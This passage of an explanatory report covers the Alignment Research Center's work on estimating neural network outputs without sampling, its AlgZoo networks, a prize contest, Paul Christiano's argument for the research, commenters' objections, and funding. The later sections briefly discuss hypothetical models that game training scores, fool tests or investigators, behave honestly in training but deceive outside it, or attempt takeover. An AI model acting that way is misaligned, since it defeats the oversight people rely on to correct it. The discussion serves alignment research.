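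Its main result so far is about multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, predicted a network's average output without running a single input through it. Their method is a version of cumulant propagation, the technique from 2022 that often gave impossible answers:

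1. Start with the averages and correlations of the random inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Use the first layer's weights to work out the averages and correlations after the multiplication.
3. Approximate the layer's non-linear step, which typically replaces negative numbers with zero, by a polynomial, and update the averages and correlations again. Drop any correlation that involves more than K units at once.
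4. Repeat for each layer and report the average at the end.

The new version depends on treating some correlations more carefully than others. The covariance between two different units usually shrinks as the network gets wider, so a rough approximation adds little error, but a unit's covariance with itself does not shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more exact calculation for terms in which a unit appears more than once. As their theory had predicted, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider when they removed this correction and a smaller one.

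For a network that is *n* units wide, sampling needs about *n*²/ε² steps to reach a squared error of ε². The best version of the new method needs about *n*/ε², so its advantage grows with the width. Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε and polynomial non-linear steps, but their experiments used the more usual kind. At a width of 256, with the same amount of computation, the new method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method became less accurate than sampling when K reached 4.

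The new method also did well on rare events. The budget in this test would have allowed 5,695 runs, so sampling was useless for anything much rarer than one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, around two in a million. It beat all the alternatives Wu and colleagues tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. By contrast, ARC's preferred approach had done worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiments on small language models.

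But the networks in the new experiments were untrained, so they had no learned behavior that could be hidden. Wu and colleagues have accuracy guarantees only for untrained networks. They did use their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They also measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. In practice, some steps that barely affect the count take up most of the running time, though they expect better programming to fix this.

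The result is still the best evidence that ARC's ideas can produce something new. Mathematicians can check the proofs and programmers can run the published code without having an opinion about AI risk.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which the team was working on when Matolcsi left.

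| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Everything, with a far cheaper estimate than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less everything, at about the same cost as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | The role of some units, but not the accuracy |

The smallest of these shows what ARC means by an explanation. Its list has only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The network multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results, using different coefficients in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. Simple geometry gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very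 close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate that closely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. ARC counted about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation and thought that was plausibly as much as training had put into the network.

Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for units with recognisable functions. One keeps track of the largest number so far, and others do the same but leave out one position. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC used the idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained one. But the idea explained only five of the trained network's 16 units. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and small errors in the approximations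 add up.

ARC called the explanation of those five units incomplete because it did not lead to a good estimate of the network's accuracy, though a researcher could easily have presented it as a success. ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough, and has challenged others to do it for the 432-parameter one. To stop a method from succeeding by luck, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over all the altered networks.

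In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, his August 2026 post about rejoining the organisation, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone for us". He said that ARC could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks. This seems to contradict ARC's explanation of the smallest one, but he probably meant that ARC needs an automatic method that also works on large networks, whereas its researchers had analysed the small ones by hand. At the end of that month, Jacob Hilton still wrote that the sampling target can be "surprisingly difficult to achieve", in the abstract of his talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026).

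One commenter replied to Christiano that they had already explained the 432-parameter network with their own tool. They posted an AI-written summary that put the network's accuracy at 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because a sampled figure contains random error and an independent calculation should differ from it slightly. The tool may have been analysing the same runs. Its code was private, but ARC's noise test could settle a claim like this in an afternoon.

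### The white-box challenge

ARC's estimates for random networks get worse as the networks get deeper, and in May 2026 it offered prizes for better ones. It ran the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions. According to AIcrowd, entrants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random network and predicts the average output of each unit in the last layer, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The program's score was its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with shares below one half counted as one half. The lowest score won.

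Entrants could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use AI as much as they liked. ARC "strongly" expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. It said its earlier prizes had been either more educational or less central to its research. ARC's researchers had judged every entry in the ELK contest, but this time a program determined the winners of $120,000 of the $150,000 in main prizes. ARC used its own discretion to award the other $30,000 to the ideas most useful to its research, under AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026).

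AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times deeper than those in the warm-up. The best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. ARC and AIcrowd then made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like ARC's more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

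| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Layers divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Runs the budget would pay for | About 65,000 | About 65,000 | About 65,000 |
| Main prizes | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Assuming two operations per weight, the redesign hardly changed the number of runs available for sampling. But it should have made ARC's method much more accurate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error is at most proportional to (layers ÷ width)<sup>K</sup>. With K = 2, that limit is 64 times lower in Phase 2 than in Phase 1.

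ARC's approach therefore lost on deep networks in Phase 1, at least with the methods people could devise in six weeks. ARC had already said that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and it openly explained why it changed the networks. But a win in Phase 2 would mostly confirm that its approach works on wide networks. It would be weaker evidence that anyone had solved the problem of depth, though ARC expected even 16 layers to be a challenge.

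One Phase 1 entry shows how contestants could beat ordinary sampling without understanding the network. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and multiplied matrices with a faster method. Its score was 4.2 times better than the sampling benchmark. Its squared error was about 2.7 times lower than the benchmark's, and part of the improvement in score came from using less than the full budget. Other entrants published enough descriptions of their methods for one participant to compile a survey, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026).

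Phase 2 of the contest closed on 17 October. An entrant wrote on the contest forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but the organisers do not seem to have published any results by early December. ARC and AIcrowd did not say at launch who would fund the prizes.

### Christiano's case for the work

Christiano returned to ARC because he thought people concerned about AI safety were undervaluing this kind of research. In *Returning to ARC* he estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

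He says most current research tries to influence how models behave in new situations, stop them from doing damage, or detect when they are misaligned. He thinks this work is valuable, but that many of the methods could fail together. For example, models might learn to seek good scores however developers adjust the training, or become too clever for people to recognise an attack even when someone points it out. Detecting the problem would then help only if developers had another way to build AI, or could stop building it.

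Christiano expects that slowing down would give people months or years, but that they would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI could help with the research, but he doubts that it would be reliable enough, or that people could check its ideas quickly enough, to make preparation unnecessary. He also sees little reason to wait for better evidence about future systems. In 2016 he wrote down his best guess about what powerful AI would look like, and he thinks it describes the AI of 2026 well.

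ARC's plan would provide a backup if two of its old assumptions are true. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational pattern has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. He thinks it less than 50% likely that explaining a pattern is not much harder than finding it. People have explained by hand the patterns they found by hand, and ARC hopes computers can do the same for patterns they find by training.

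He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically, make them work for models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

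The second figure is small because it accounts for the chance of failure. If the whole reduction came from that 10% chance, success would have to remove a fifth of the risk on average, since 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Christiano thinks success would cut the risk by "a lot", which is more than a fifth, but other methods might have worked anyway and someone else might have made the same discoveries later. He also counts some smaller benefits of the research. A donor who accepts the rest of the argument but puts ARC's chance of success at 1% would calculate a reduction of about 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.4.

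Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is "a significant probability" that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. This is much more useful to a funder than his forecasts about ELK, but he did not say which result would convince him or how large a probability he meant. The AlgZoo challenge would be a natural test. By 12 November, ARC had announced no solution to it on its website, where the newest post was still the essay on its research plans.

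### Objections in the comments

Christiano raised one of the main objections himself. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, a capable researcher might do more good by improving how companies use the methods they have. He answers that both kinds of work are worth doing and that very few people are doing ARC's kind.

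Another commenter thought Christiano was far too generous to existing methods. In their view, most alignment work at AI companies consists of adding training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and none of the techniques in use has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano thought such changes were more likely to help. If the commenter is right, the world needs a backup more than Christiano thinks, though that doesn't make ARC's backup any more likely to work.

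A more basic objection is that even a perfect explanation of a model's calculations would not show which of them matter. Following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted and the circumstances, and those facts are not in the model. Someone still has to decide what counts as a bad outcome, and the commenter thought this decision was most of the problem.

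ARC's plan leaves much of that decision for later. ARC's essay describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda. Christiano gave another commenter an example of how an explanation might help anyway. Someone could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when the model starts an attempt to take over, even though ARC's program would never report that the model is "trying" to do so. He acknowledged that this fails if the model could also fool the investigators. ARC would then have to refer to the real causes of what people observe, such as the diamond itself rather than its picture, and he called his ideas about this "far from a complete story".

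Another reader asked why a model that learns to fool tests would not also learn to fool ARC's explanations. Christiano replied that a score based on an explanation, unlike an ordinary training score, could depend on what the model would do outside training, and so could penalise a model that is honest in training but would deceive outside it. This difference is real only if ARC's program finds the part of the model responsible for the deception. ARC would still have to test the method against adversarial models.

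Someone also warned that good explanations could help developers build more capable AI more cheaply. ARC can't easily dismiss the warning, because it wants to use its estimates to train models, and Wu and colleagues present more efficient training as a possible benefit.

### Who pays for ARC now

The British government's AI Security Institute is the only current funder that ARC has confirmed in its recent research. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ARC received money for their work from the institute's Alignment Project, but don't give the amount or dates. Wu also had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, and Winer acknowledges a grant from the US Department of Energy.

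British funding makes ARC less dependent on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, who supplied most of its publicly identified money before 2025. It also comes from an institute that can employ its own technical experts. But the institute does have a tie to ARC, since Christiano went to work for the institute's American counterpart in 2024.

ARC has probably raised more money than this acknowledgement shows. At the theory team's 2024 rate of spending, ARC's savings would have fallen roughly $600,000 short of covering the team's work through the end of 2026, even without the contest prizes. But in August, ARC was planning to "grow rapidly". It was hiring a chief of staff, whose duties would include funding, and someone to automate as much of its research as possible. It expected to look for more researchers within a few months.

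The donors who filled that gap are not publicly known. SFF's 2025 list and its 2026 main-round list don't include ARC. ARC's tax return for 2025 should at least show how much it raised that year.

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, which could complicate ARC's future funding. If the foundation gave money to ARC, he would be on the boards of both the donor and the recipient. *Returning to ARC* came out before that appointment and describes no safeguards for such a case. The foundation could mostly solve this by publishing a rule that he takes no part in decisions about ARC, much as SFF does for assessors with a conflict of interest.
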